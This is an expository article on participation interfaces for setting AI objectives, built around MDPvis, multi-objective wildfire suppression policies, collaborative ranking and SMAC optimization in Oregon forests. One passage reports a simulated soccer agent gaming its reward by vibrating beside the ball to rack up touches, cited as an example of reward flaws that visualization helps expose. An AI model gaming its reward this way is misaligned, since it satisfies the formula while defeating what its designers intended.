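# Participation interfaces for setting the objectives of AI systems in sequential decisions and joint ranking

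## What participation interfaces are and the two problems they serve

A participation interface is a software tool for people who want different things from the same AI system. It lets them see what their interests would imply for the system's decisions, negotiate the trade-offs among those interests, or both. These people are the system's stakeholders, meaning everyone its decisions affect, whether or not they use it. Sean McGregor introduced the term in 2022, and his first example was managing forest fires.

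When lightning starts a fire in a national forest in the United States, the forest manager can send crews to suppress it or let it burn out. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* that the smoke and firefighting bills come immediately, while the benefits of a fire, such as larger timber harvests and milder fires in later years, take much longer to appear. Timber companies, home owners and wildlife biologists value these outcomes differently, and their disputes over forest policy in the Pacific Northwest occasionally turned violent in the 1990s.

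A simulator can estimate the days of smoke, the timber harvest and the brush left to fuel the next fire, but it can't determine how many smoky days a healthier pine forest is worth. According to McGregor and colleagues, there is a single defensible way to score suppression costs and timber revenue because they have market prices, while air, water, ecology and recreation have no prices and can be scored in many ways. Even the scoring of priced outcomes can vary, though, because one of the groups they model is a decision maker who does not pay for the fire crews and whose score therefore leaves out that expense.

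McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, asked whether a forest management system should center on the naturalist or the home owner, and argued that such questions have no objective answers and "require political processes". In his illustration, replacing the home owner's objective with the naturalist's changed the computed recommendation from suppressing all fires to letting all of them burn. This contrast is somewhat simplified. When McGregor and colleagues gave home owners an interest in recreation as well as in clean air, the best policy they found suppressed about 80% of fires, because hikers and campers like the open pine forest that frequent light fires produce. The recommendation still depended on whose interests were used, even though the forest and the simulator stayed the same.

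Under the US Forest Service's *2024 Letter of Intent for Wildland Fires* (2024), regional foresters could still approve or disapprove the use of natural ignitions. The agency's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), dated April 28, required full suppression of every unplanned fire on national forest land. Scripps News, in *'Full suppression'* (2026), called this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend toward using fire as a management tool. Richards (2026), in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reported the dispute that followed. Brian Fennessy, who heads the new US Wildland Fire Service, argued that firefighters, not the land agencies, should decide when a fire may burn. The disagreement is partly about how fires would behave, since officials expected small ones to grow rapidly in a year of low snowpack and great heat. The rest is about whose losses count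 and who gets to decide that.

### Eliciting interests and negotiating them

McGregor defined participation interfaces as systems "by which people can understand stakeholder interests in an AI system", negotiate "the trade-off space among those interests", or do both. This definition is broad enough to include a tool that only displays interests, or one that only a few insiders ever use. It does not require the outcome to be binding, and McGregor conceded that such interfaces do not by themselves solve the problem of who holds the power to decide.

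He proposed two types. An interest elicitation interface helps people find out and express what they want from a system. His example was MDPvis, in which a user changes the objective of a simulated forest policy and looks at the forest that results. An interest negotiation interface helps people work out a compromise once their interests are known. His example was JointReview, which judges used to rearrange a computed ranking of prize entries. He also counted WeBuildAI, in which models of stakeholders vote on where food donations go. The ambition has since spread beyond these tools, and *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) presents participation as a democratic approach to human-centered AI in general.

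The distinction between eliciting and negotiating comes from labor relations. In interest-based bargaining, the parties negotiate over their interests, the things they care about, rather than their positions, the particular outcomes they demand. A homeowner's position might be "put out every fire", and the interest behind it may be protecting a child with asthma. An ecologist's position might be "let it burn", and the interest may be preserving a stand of old pines that needs light fires to survive. These positions contradict each other, but the interests leave some room for agreement. Crews might let a fire burn while the wind carries its smoke away from town, or clear brush by hand near the houses.

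FMCS's *Interest-Based Bargaining* (2026), a leaflet from the US federal mediation service, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The parties identify the issue and say why it is a problem.
2. They identify their individual and shared interests.
3. They generate options, as many as they can, without judging them yet.
4. They agree on objective criteria for judging the options.
5. They select a solution from the options that meet the criteria.

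The order matters because the options in step 3 are supposed to satisfy the interests from step 2, and the criteria in step 4 refer to those interests. McGregor concluded that the method can work for AI systems only after someone has solved the elicitation problem, which is harder there than at a bargaining table. A union negotiator can state an interest in a sentence, but an optimizing system needs it as a formula, and most stakeholders don't know the formula for what they want. He proposed solving this by trial and error, in which a person guesses at the formula, the computer works out the best policy for it, and the person sees from the consequences what the guess left out.

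Two features of interest-based bargaining do not transfer well to software. The first is consensus. FMCS asks for a solution that every member of the group supports, not just a majority, whereas an optimizer returns a policy for whatever formula it receives, including one that nobody has agreed to. The second is the relationship between the parties. Education Minnesota's *Interest Based Bargaining Overview* (2021), from a teachers' union, warns that the process takes a lot of time, that monetary issues are hard to discuss in it, and that people feel betrayed if it fails. Faster computation might shorten the process, but it is hard to see how it would ease the sense of betrayal.

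### Decisions in sequence

The first of the two problems is a run of decisions in which each choice alters the situation that the next one must deal with. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise (for a forest: its vegetation, its brush and the weather at the moment of ignition);
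- a set of actions $A$ (suppress, or let burn);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R$, which turns what happens into a number;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The process then runs in a loop. At step $t$ the forest is in state $s_t$, the manager takes action $a_t$, chance and the action together produce the next state $s_{t+1}$, and the step earns a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state, so it covers fires that have not started yet. Its value is the total reward it can be expected to earn, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor. For a run of $h$ decisions,

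$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance might bring, and the factor $\gamma^{t}$ shrinks the reward at step $t$ before it joins the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at the next decision counts for nine tenths of the same reward today, and a reward at the decision after that for 0.81. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

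All of this assumes a single reward number per step, but the home owner and the ecologist would choose different numbers. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) therefore keeps the objectives separate. The reward is a list of numbers, one for each of $d$ objectives, and the value of a policy is also a list, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_d^{\pi})$. A list is more informative than a single number, but two lists often cannot be put in order, because one policy may be better for smoke and worse for ecology.

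A weighted sum restores the order. Multiply each objective by a weight, add the results, and compare the totals:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + w_2 V_2^{\pi} + \dots + w_d V_d^{\pi},$$

with positive weights that add up to 1.

The Pareto front needs no weights. A policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, that is, when $V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi}$ for every objective $i$ and $V_i^{\pi'} > V_i^{\pi}$ for at least one. Hardly anyone would dispute discarding a dominated policy. The front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving from one of them to another improves one objective only by worsening another, so people have to negotiate over which to choose.

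### Two invented fires

In this invented example, a forest will have two fires, and the manager's policy is either to let both burn or to suppress both. Homeowners score each smoky day −1. Ecologists score a fire +5 if the manager lets it burn and −5 if the manager suppresses it. The discount factor is 0.9.

A fire that burns freely smokes for 10 days. Suppressing the first fire produces no smoke, but it leaves brush on the ground that makes the second fire harder to fight. Crews have an even chance of containing the second fire without smoke. If it escapes, it smokes for 30 days, so the expected number of smoky days is 15. The ecologists' −5 still applies if the second fire escapes, because a fire fed by that much brush burns too fiercely to benefit the forest.

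| Policy | Smoke, both fires | Ecology, both fires |
|---|---|---|
| Let both burn | −10 + 0.9 × (−10) = **−19** | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = **+9.5** |
| Suppress both | 0 + 0.9 × (−15) = **−13.5** | −5 + 0.9 × (−5) = **−9.5** |

The bad second fire has a real counterpart. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (2024) presents modeling in which trying to suppress all wildfires makes the ecological effects of fires more severe. Over a human lifespan, the modeled impact of this bias toward severe fires is greater than that of fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

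Neither policy dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front. In the table, suppression prevents only 5.5 of the home owners' 19 discounted days of smoke. They might not have guessed this, and a home owner who learns it may bargain differently.

To choose between the policies by weighted sum, give smoke the weight $w$ and ecology the weight $1 - w$. The scores are

$$\text{let both burn: } -19w + 9.5(1 - w) = 9.5 - 28.5w,$$

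$$\text{suppress both: } -13.5w - 9.5(1 - w) = -9.5 - 4w.$$

They are equal when $24.5w = 19$, or $w \approx 0.78$. Below that weight the best policy is to let both fires burn, and above it the best policy is to suppress both. The arithmetic doesn't determine which side of 0.78 to choose. Suppression avoids 5.5 days of smoke but loses 19 points of ecology, so the manager who picks a weight is deciding whether a day of smoke matters more or less than about 3.5 points of ecology. This is a political decision, though it looks like a setting in a program.

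The weight is also easy to misread. Its meaning depends on the scoring units, so 0.78 does not mean that smoke gets 78% of the attention. If the ecologists had scored each fire +10 or −10, the policy would have switched at about 0.87, even with the forest unchanged. The policy also doesn't change in proportion to the weight. It stays the same as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.7, then flips between 0.77 and 0.78. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of having an engineer adjust the weights until the behavior looks acceptable. The engineer is guessing both what people prefer and what the weights will do, which puts decision power "where it does not belong".

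The discount factor is also a political choice in this example. If it is lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, the best policy switches at a smoke weight of about 0.67. For a group that had settled on a weight of 0.7, the best policy would change from letting both fires burn to suppressing both, because the second fire now matters less. If an interface lets users set the weights but fixes the discount factor in advance, they have no say in that choice.

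Suppose a third policy, letting fires burn only in mild weather, would bring totals of −17 for smoke and +1 for ecology. Neither extreme policy beats it on both counts, so it belongs on the Pareto front, and plenty of people might accept it as a compromise. But no choice of weights would select it, so people who can only adjust the weights would never see it. Even at the switching point, where the two extremes both score about −12.6, it scores about −13.0. Hayes and colleagues use the term convex hull for the policies that some set of weights would select. The Pareto front can also contain policies outside the convex hull, such as this one.

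Choosing at random between the extremes, with suitable probabilities, would do better on average than the compromise, scoring −17 for smoke and about +2.6 for ecology. Hayes and colleagues show that such mixtures can replace the missing part of the front, but they add that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. People living in a smoke-filled valley might also object to a random choice.

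Someone has to pick a point from the front, and few people can state their weights when asked. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the most common workaround, which is to show the decision maker a few options, ask which is best, and infer the weights from the answers. With two options at a time, this is a pairwise comparison, which is much easier to answer than "what is your $w$?" However, whoever selects the pairs has some influence over what can be learned from the answers.

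### One order from many judges

In the second problem, collaborative ranking, several people judge a set of items, such as research papers, grant applications or prize entries, and the group needs a single ranking. This is difficult because the judges disagree and each has usually seen only some of the items. The problem doesn't involve a sequence of events over time, and it doesn't require a simulator.

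McGregor's version collects a ranking from each reviewer and computes a cost for any proposed overall order. The cost is high where the order violates what a reviewer said. One simple cost of this kind counts the violations. Write $a \succ_j b$ when judge $j$ places item $a$ above item $b$, and let $\sigma(a)$ be the position of $a$ in the proposed order, with 1 at the top. Then

$$C(\sigma) = \sum_{j} \; \#\{(a, b) : a \succ_j b \text{ and } \sigma(a) > \sigma(b)\},$$

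the number of times that the order puts an item below one that a judge thought worse. The computer searches for the order with the lowest cost. A judge who never compared two items adds nothing to the cost of either arrangement of them.

Several orders can tie for the lowest cost. Suppose three judges rank three entries: one ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each violate four judgments, and every other order violates five, so any of the three entries could come first. Somebody has to break the tie or change the rule so that it does not arise, for instance by giving one judge's opinion more weight, which would mean choosing $w$ again.

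Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which are procedures for turning several people's preferences into one decision or ranking. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) notes that theories of deliberation arose in response to this mechanical approach. Deliberation lets people give reasons and change their minds, whereas a sum of violations takes no account of reasons. McGregor wanted some aggregation and some deliberation. The judges in his example received a computed order, moved entries up and down, and watched the costs change as they argued. He thought that simply accepting the machine's order would not have been human-centered.

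### Five questions to put to any interface

The same software can produce a forest policy that a whole region has bargained over or one that a single analyst has tuned. To tell which it is, we first have to ask who took part. Thirty experts, a random sample of the public and the people who live downwind are all stakeholders in some sense, but they are not interchangeable.

In the two-fire example, participants could change the weight on smoke, the discount factor, how ecology is scored, or the list of policies on offer. Most projects let outsiders change very little of this. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 participatory projects and found only 8 in which stakeholders had a say over the type of model and its features, its objective or its decision thresholds.

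Designers can combine people's opinions through a weighted sum, a vote or a negotiated agreement, and these methods can produce different results from the same opinions, as the tied prize entries suggest. The participants, a small panel or the agency that commissioned the work may make the final decision. In the national forests in 2026, an order from above overrode any balance that a local process might have reached.

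Researchers can evaluate a participation interface by checking whether the optimizer found a good policy, whether participants understood and liked the tool, whether opposing groups moved closer to agreement, or whether a real decision came out differently. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others.

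## Forest fires in Oregon: an interface for changing the reward function

MDPvis, McGregor's example of an interest elicitation interface, began as a tool for finding software errors. Around 2015, computer scientists and forestry economists at Oregon State University were computing fire policies with two programs. A simulator generated possible futures for a forest, and an optimizer searched for the policy with the highest expected reward. An error in either program could produce a bad policy, and because each simulated future depends partly on chance, the error might show up in one run and not the next. The group built MDPvis, a web page of controls and charts, to make such errors visible.

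*Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated soccer player. Its programmers rewarded it for touching the ball because they expected possession to lead to goals. The optimizer found a policy in which the player stood beside the ball and vibrated to touch it as many times as possible. The reward seems reasonable, and its flaw becomes obvious only when someone watches the player's behavior. Home owners and ecologists face much the same problem when they try to write down what they want from a forest, so a tool for catching programmers' mistakes could plausibly help them too.

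### Controls and charts

The top of the screen has four panels. The reward panel lists numbers that the user can edit, such as the value of harvested timber. The model panel controls the simulator's settings, including the number of time steps, the number of futures it generates and the effectiveness of the fire crews. It can also hold the optimizer's settings. The policy panel shows the current rule for fighting fires as editable numbers. The history panel keeps each set of rollouts (simulated futures under a given policy) and the settings that produced them.

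In the wildfire version, the policy resembles a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{suppress}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_k x_k)}}.$$

The values $x_1, \dots, x_k$ describe the situation when a fire starts, such as the date and the amount of fuel on the ground. The coefficients $\theta$ are the numbers in the policy panel. A positive coefficient on fuel makes suppression more likely as fuel builds up, so a user who requests a new policy can see which considerations gained or lost importance. This would not work for a neural network, because a person could not interpret its numbers.

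Below the panels are histograms, fan charts and pictures of individual rollouts. The histograms show how a variable, such as the fuel on the landscape, is distributed across all the rollouts at one moment, and the fan charts show how that distribution changes over time. The outer edges of a fan mark the highest and lowest values in any rollout. Inside it, each band covers a tenth of the rollouts, and the bands darken toward the median. If the user selects only the largest fires in one chart, the others redraw to match. Once few rollouts remain, the fan turns into separate lines, and clicking on a line brings up pictures of that rollout. For wildfires these are maps of timber and fuel, which the foresters were already producing for their own work.

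### Raising the value of timber

McGregor and colleagues use an invented landscape to show what a user should expect when the reward function changes. At first, its trees have little market value, so fighting a fire costs more than the timber it saves is worth. The best policy therefore never suppresses a fire, and the chart of suppression expenses stays at zero.

The user then raises the value of timber in the reward panel until harvests are worth billions of dollars. The old policy was optimal only for the old values, so MDPvis has a button that optimizes a new policy and puts its coefficients in the policy panel. A second button generates rollouts by running the simulator under the new policy, then redraws the charts and adds an entry to the history. Fires now destroy valuable trees, so the new policy should suppress more fires, and suppression expenses should rise. If neither changes,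 there is probably a bug.

To compare the two sets of rollouts, the user presses a second button beside the earlier entry in the history. The fan charts then show the difference between the sets at each percentile, such as the 90th percentile of one minus the 90th percentile of the other. A band above zero in year 20 means that this part of the range has moved up, but not necessarily that every future has. The reward, model and policy panels also show differences, and the user can't edit them until the comparison ends.

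Such a chart can show a trade-off over time that is hard to see in a single total. If all fires are left to burn, more land should burn at first than if all are suppressed, but less later, because the early fires use up the fuel. A home owner comparing the two policies could see how many bad years come before the better ones. The discounted total reward includes the same years, but the later ones are already weighted by the discount factor.

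The session would be much slower with the full wildfire simulator. McGregor and colleagues reported in 2017 that simulating one 100-year future could take up to seven hours, so simulating ten in sequence could take almost three days. They also wrote that MDPvis did not yet give stakeholders automatic optimization. It had an optimize button, but the button only passes a request to an optimizer, and the quality of the policy depends on that optimizer. The group therefore turned to a different optimizer and a faster substitute for the simulator.

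### Four requests to any simulator

MDPvis sends requests to a small web server, which translates them into commands that the simulator or optimizer can run (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015, *MDPVIS*). MDPvis itself contains no model of a forest.

| Request | When MDPvis sends it | What the server returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | When the user connects to a simulator | The controls to display, each with a name, a description, a current value, a minimum and a maximum |
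| Rollouts | On connection, and when the user wants new simulated futures | The value of each variable at every time step of every rollout |
| Optimize | When the user wants a new policy | New numbers for the policy |
| State | When the user clicks on one rollout | Details and images of that future |

The instructions published with the MDPvis code include a sample reply to the rollouts request. In one future, the first step has a burn time of 4.261 and a timber harvest of 251, and the second has a burn time of 40.261 and no harvest. Only the labels are specific to forests, so MDPvis would draw the same kinds of charts if the labels were virus counts and infected cells.

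The group tested this by connecting MDPvis to simulators that other researchers had written, including a model of HIV treatment, a pendulum that the computer has to balance, and 55 Atari games. Another was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Random noise should have spread the Mountain Car rollouts apart, but the fan chart showed a single line. The noise setting had no effect because of a mismatch in capitalization. The group submitted a correction, which the maintainers accepted a day later.

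The design also lets whoever writes the server's reply to the initialize request choose which numbers appear in the reward panel and how far a user can move them. The MDPvis website's description of the wildfire demonstration mentions only two items in the reward, the volume of harvested trees and the money spent on suppression. If the reward has no other terms, a homeowner who wants to penalize smoke, or someone who wants to protect wildlife, would first have to persuade a programmer to add one.

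The optimize request is also optional. Without it, users can still edit a policy by hand and see what happens, but they can't ask which policy would best serve their interests. This seriously limits interest elicitation, which depends on seeing what a stated interest leads to.

### Questions for testing a reward

*Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015) lists 24 questions that a user might investigate with the tool. One is whether the rewards reflect the stakeholder's preferences, and the suggested method is to look at the parameters of the reward function. The 2017 list of 26 questions keeps this one but suggests examining the rewards earned by individual rollouts instead. This is an improvement, since most home owners can't judge a coefficient but could recognize that a summer full of smoke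 had received too good a score. In both versions, though, an expert could answer the question without consulting a home owner.

Several other questions concern what happens when the reward changes. Do small changes in the parameters produce different policies? Does the policy respond properly to a new reward? Do the rewards of two policies come from different components, such as timber for one and low firefighting costs for the other? The last question matters for negotiation because two policies with nearly equal total rewards may benefit different people.

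McGregor and colleagues advise against relying on a policy that is unstable under similar reward functions. This is sound advice for an engineer who is unsure of the right numbers, but it needs care when groups disagree. In the two-fire example, nothing was wrong with the model, but a tiny change in the weight on smoke changed the best policy because the groups' claims balanced at that point. Negotiators would want to know where that point is, and they would still have to choose a policy if their preferred weights lay close to it.

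A subtler problem is that the search's starting point can affect whose interests the result serves. The wildfire optimizer improved its policy in small steps, so it could stop at a local optimum, a policy better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a search that starts from suppressing every fire may end at a policy that keeps firefighting costs low, while one that starts from letting every fire burn may end at a policy that maximizes ecological value. An analyst could therefore favor one group through the choice of starting policy, without touching the reward panel. The suggested check is to restart the search from a completely different policy and compare the results.

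### What the first users found

The users in the published study were the group's own forestry economists, who had formulated the fire problem and co-authored the papers. They worked with the doctoral student who had programmed MDPvis. McGregor and colleagues call the results anecdotal evidence that the tool is useful, which seems right, but the users did find serious errors the first time they tried it.

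When they opened the maps of the most extreme fires, they saw that fires were not spreading east or south from their starting points. Rectangular patches of harvested timber had hidden the odd shapes of the smaller fires. They also found that the weather differed slightly between two policies that should have faced identical conditions, because the simulator drew its random numbers differently depending on whether crews fought a fire. A manager could in effect try policies until good weather came up. In a dispute between stakeholders, this second error is probably more damaging, because one side's policy might win by luck.

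The optimizer also failed to find even a local optimum, since the users could easily improve on its policies by adjusting the coefficients themselves. They tentatively traced this to a division by zero. Stakeholders would therefore have been wrong to assume that the optimize button gave them the best policy for their interests.

The most surprising result was that letting every fire burn earned more than suppressing every fire, the reverse of common practice. It was not clear at first whether this was a bug. With only timber and firefighting costs in the reward, the comparison is simple enough to write out. Let $p$ be the value of a unit of timber, $H_b$ and $H_s$ the discounted harvests under the let-burn and suppress-all policies, and $C_s$ the discounted cost of suppression. Letting fires burn has no suppression cost, so its advantage is

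$$V_b - V_s = p\,(H_b - H_s) + C_s.$$

After fixing some bugs, the group found that the harvest hardly depended on the policy, except when old trees that had stopped growing covered the landscape, which rarely happened in the model. The term with $p$ therefore almost vanishes, and letting fires burn comes out ahead by roughly the cost of suppression. Raising the value of timber, as in the invented session, would barely affect the choice between these two policies.

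McGregor and colleagues tried other simulators of federal land and concluded that the result accurately reflected the real trade-offs. They thought a more interesting research question would require private land or different harvest levels. Another option was to change what the reward counted. When they used the home owners' reward, which counted clean air and recreation, they got a policy that suppressed most fires. If an interface lets people adjust only the value of timber, they could attribute the result to the forest when it came from the choice of terms in the reward.

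### Stakeholders as a role without a design

The 2015 paper named stakeholders among the people whose analysis the interface supports, along with programmers and decision makers. By 2017, McGregor and colleagues had replaced that list with domain experts, software developers and optimization researchers. They still described "policy stakeholders", such as a home owner in the region the model covers, as one of four roles, but did not design for them because doing so would limit the design options for the other three. They designed for domain experts such as Forest Service land managers who were willing to spend time learning how an MDP works.

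This choice is reasonable for a debugging tool, but it becomes awkward when McGregor uses the same tool in 2022 to illustrate how stakeholders can discover their interests. MDPvis meets the half of his definition about understanding interests, since anyone who can operate the controls can explore what a home owner's reward would lead to. In the published use study, however, the users were experts, and they learned mostly about their own software.

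MDPvis has the functions a participation interface needs, but whether it works as one is an open question. None of these papers reports a test in which home owners, timber companies, environmental groups or other affected people used it. The project has therefore published no evidence that such people could understand the charts, that changing a reward helped them discover what they wanted, or that opposing groups moved closer together.

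### Barriers outside the software

A better interface would remove only some of the obstacles. Migineishvili, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire and Forest Management*, interviewed 12 people who work in this field in the United States, mostly in the Pacific Northwest. Four came from public land agencies, three from non-profit organizations, three from industry and two from universities. The interviews were about mapping and modeling tools in general, not MDPvis, and covered technical problems and relations with the public.

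One participant, a researcher at a public agency, pointed out that the law requires public involvement in managing forests. Several wanted more of it, and one argued that the people who live with the consequences should be the main customers for new tools. But some of the people most at risk are hard to locate or contact. Participants also described widespread distrust. A forest ecologist said the public presumes that forestry is unethical and driven by money. A demonstration that scores a forest by timber harvest and firefighting costs would probably change few people's minds.

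Another barrier is that much of the relevant knowledge and judgment never gets written down. Experienced local staff often keep their knowledge of the landscape to themselves, and reports from different specialists may be combined without being integrated. A participant from a public agency said that district managers have a lot of discretion and that their priorities are "not always value-explicit". A reward panel could help by requiring managers to put a number on each priority, which others could then dispute. Managers who value their discretion might not want to use one for that reason.

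The same forest ecologist said that foresters lack the funds even to fight fires, so more information may not lead to better management. If residents spent months agreeing on a policy and the agency then couldn't pay for the crews the policy required, they would have good reason to distrust the next invitation to participate.

Migineishvili and colleagues suggest participatory mapping, in which residents add their knowledge of a place and its risks to a shared map. They note that most such projects consist of a single workshop, and call for longer engagement and clarity about who controls the data. They acknowledge as a limitation that their study did not include members of Indigenous tribes or residents of rural communities near forests, although four participants worked closely with such groups. Their account of what keeps affected people from participating therefore comes from professionals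 who have tried to involve them.

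## Forest fires in Oregon: the best policy for each of four groups

When a homeowner changes a reward in MDPvis, an optimizer has to test many policies, each on many simulated futures, because a policy could do well in any single future by luck. The Oregon State group's simulator took up to seven hours to simulate one 100-year future of the Deschutes National Forest. In the 2017 study by McGregor and colleagues, the optimizer tested policies in batches of ten and ran each policy on 30 futures. A single batch could have taken almost three months if its 300 futures had been run one after another on the full simulator.

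The simulator is slow because it is so detailed. It divides the landscape into about a million pixels, each with 13 variables that affect how fire spreads. After every lightning strike, it calculates the fire's path from hourly weather, updates the vegetation and schedules the timber harvest. The group built a surrogate, a fast stand-in that recombines the slow simulator's past results, because designing and validating a faster simulator could easily have taken more time than it saved. They paired the surrogate with a search method called SMAC.

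### Stitching new futures from old ones

The surrogate has to show what would happen under a policy that nobody has simulated. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing method for this in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*. They used the full simulator to generate one future for each of 360 policies, and for every fire they stored the state of the forest before and after, the weather and the reward. This could take thousands of hours of computing, but they had to do it only once, and they could use the same records for all the reward functions they later tried.

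The surrogate then builds a new future one fire at a time:

1. It takes the current forest and finds the most similar forest in the records for the same year of the simulation.
2. It adopts the fire in that record, including the ignition point and the weather.
3. It applies the new policy to that fire, which gives "suppress" or "let burn".
4. It looks up the forest and the reward that followed from that action.
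5. It removes the record so that no other future in the set can reuse it, and starts again from the new forest.

Similarity depends on seven measures of the landscape, such as canopy height and the number of pixels with heavy fuel. The original method, Model-Free Monte Carlo, would also have to match the weather and the action. With that many variables, nearly every record is a poor match, and the number of stored futures needed grows exponentially as variables are added.

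The group could leave the weather out because fires and fire crews don't change it. Let $x$ stand for the forest, $w$ for the weather and ignition point, and $a$ for the action, with a prime marking the next step. Then

$$\Pr(x', w' \mid x, w, a) = \Pr(w')\,\Pr(x' \mid x, w, a).$$

The next fire's weather $w'$ is independent of what came before, so the weather in any record is an equally good random draw. The new version is called Model-Free Monte Carlo with independencies because it uses this property.

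Step 4 could bias the simulation if each record held only the action that the old policy took, because the surrogate would often have to skip records until it found one with the right action. For example, if the old policies mostly fought fires in dry weather, a new policy of suppressing every fire would draw most of its records from dry weather, and its simulated century would be too dry. McGregor and colleagues avoided this by simulating both actions for every stored fire.

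They tested the surrogate on three new policies, comparing its futures with 30 from the full simulator. They measured how far the median line in an MDPvis fan chart moved, over 20 variables such as burned area and timber loss. The 360 original policies all decided by weather and date, and for a new policy of that kind even a random selection of stored futures gave accurate charts. The second policy was harder. It suppressed fires in the top half of the map and let the rest burn, as a manager might if houses stood in one half. The original method barely improved on this policy with more records, while the new one quickly became accurate. The third policy switched from letting fires burn to suppressing all of them once fuel had built up, and here a version of the new method without the extra records did better.

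The results are encouraging for a typical year. But the test covered only medians, and a homeowner with asthma may care more about the worst summer in ten.

### A policy with 14 thresholds

Testing a policy with the surrogate takes little computation, but someone still has to choose which policies to test. McGregor and colleagues restricted the search to policies that a forest manager could read. Each policy is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

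| Question about the fire | Adjustable thresholds | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will rain or snow probably end it within 8 days? | None | Fixed |
| How many pixels have heavy fuel? | 2 | 0 to 1,000,000 |
| How dry is the fuel, on a standard index? | 4 | 0 to 100 |
| How close is the date to the start or end of the fire season? | 8 | 0 to 90 |

The number of thresholds doubles at each level because each branch has its own. For example, a manager might tolerate more fuel when rain is on the way. The group set the eight-day limit after talking with land managers and considering how far ahead weather forecasts are useful.

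The tree does not use the fire's location, so a home owner who mainly wanted to fight fires near houses and leave the others alone could not get that policy from the optimizer, whatever reward they entered. The test with the divided map had shown that the surrogate could handle such a policy, so this limit came from the choice of tree.

### How SMAC searches

Thresholds are hard to optimize because raising one slightly may change no decisions, or it may change how crews treat dozens of fires. SMAC, which Frank Hutter and colleagues developed for tuning the settings of algorithms, doesn't need results to change smoothly with the thresholds. It fits a statistical model to the policies tested so far and uses it to predict which untested ones are worth trying.

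The model is a random forest, made up here of ten regression trees. Each tree sorts the tested policies into groups by their thresholds. To predict the reward of a new policy, SMAC finds the group it falls into in each tree and averages the rewards of the tested policies there. It uses the spread of those rewards as a measure of uncertainty.

SMAC then has to decide between policies that look good and policies it has little information about. Let $\mu$ be the predicted reward of a policy, $\sigma$ the uncertainty and $f_{\max}$ the best reward so far. The expected improvement is

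$$EI = \sigma\,[\,z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\,], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ the share of its area to the left of $z$. It is the average amount by which a trial would beat the current best, counting a failure as zero.

Suppose the best reward so far is 100. One candidate has a predicted reward of 98 with an uncertainty of 2, and another a predicted reward of 90 with an uncertainty of 20. The formula gives an expected improvement of about 0.17 for the first and 4.0 for the second, so the policy with the worse prediction is the better one to try. SMAC actually averages the square of the improvement,

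$$GEI = \sigma^2\,[\,(z^2 + 1)\,\Phi(z) + z\,\phi(z)\,],$$

which favors long shots even more. The scores become about 0.3 and 84.

In each round, SMAC searches near the ten best policies it has found and adds 10,000 random policies as candidates. It picks the five candidates with the highest scores and another five at random, tests all ten on the surrogate and rebuilds the random forest. The random picks make it harder for an analyst to favor one group by choosing the starting policy.

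McGregor and colleagues also chose SMAC because, unlike more common methods, it doesn't require a user to specify how smoothly rewards vary between policies. That suits a tool in which a stakeholder changes the reward and presses a button without help from a machine learning researcher.

### Five components and four groups

The group built its reward functions from five components. Suppression is the cost of fighting fires, which rises with their size and duration. Timber is the volume harvested. Air quality is a penalty for each smoky day. Ecology and recreation are penalties on the squared distance between the forest's vegetation and two different targets. The ecology target is the official restoration target for the Deschutes, where managers are trying to bring back the landscape they believe existed before Europeans arrived. The recreation target is the forest that hikers and campers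 like, with old, widely spaced ponderosa pines.

| Reward function | What it counts | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Ecology among other outcomes, but not firefighting costs | Let most fires burn |
| Home owners | Air quality and recreation | Suppress about 80% |
| Timber | Harvest and firefighting costs | Let most fires burn |
| Composite | All five components, added without weights | Let most fires burn |

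The home owners' policy is a compromise between their two interests, clean air and open pine forest. McGregor and colleagues observed that a reward with several components usually leads to a policy that either suppresses fires or lets them burn by default, with exceptions for unusual fires, which the thresholds identify.

According to the study, the politics and timber rewards led to similar policies for different reasons. The reason for the politics reward was ecological, since decades of suppression had left far more vegetation than the restoration target allows, and fire removes it. The timber reward favored larger harvests, which, perhaps surprisingly, often followed fires in the simulator because of how the harvest scheduler responds to the size, age and species of the trees.

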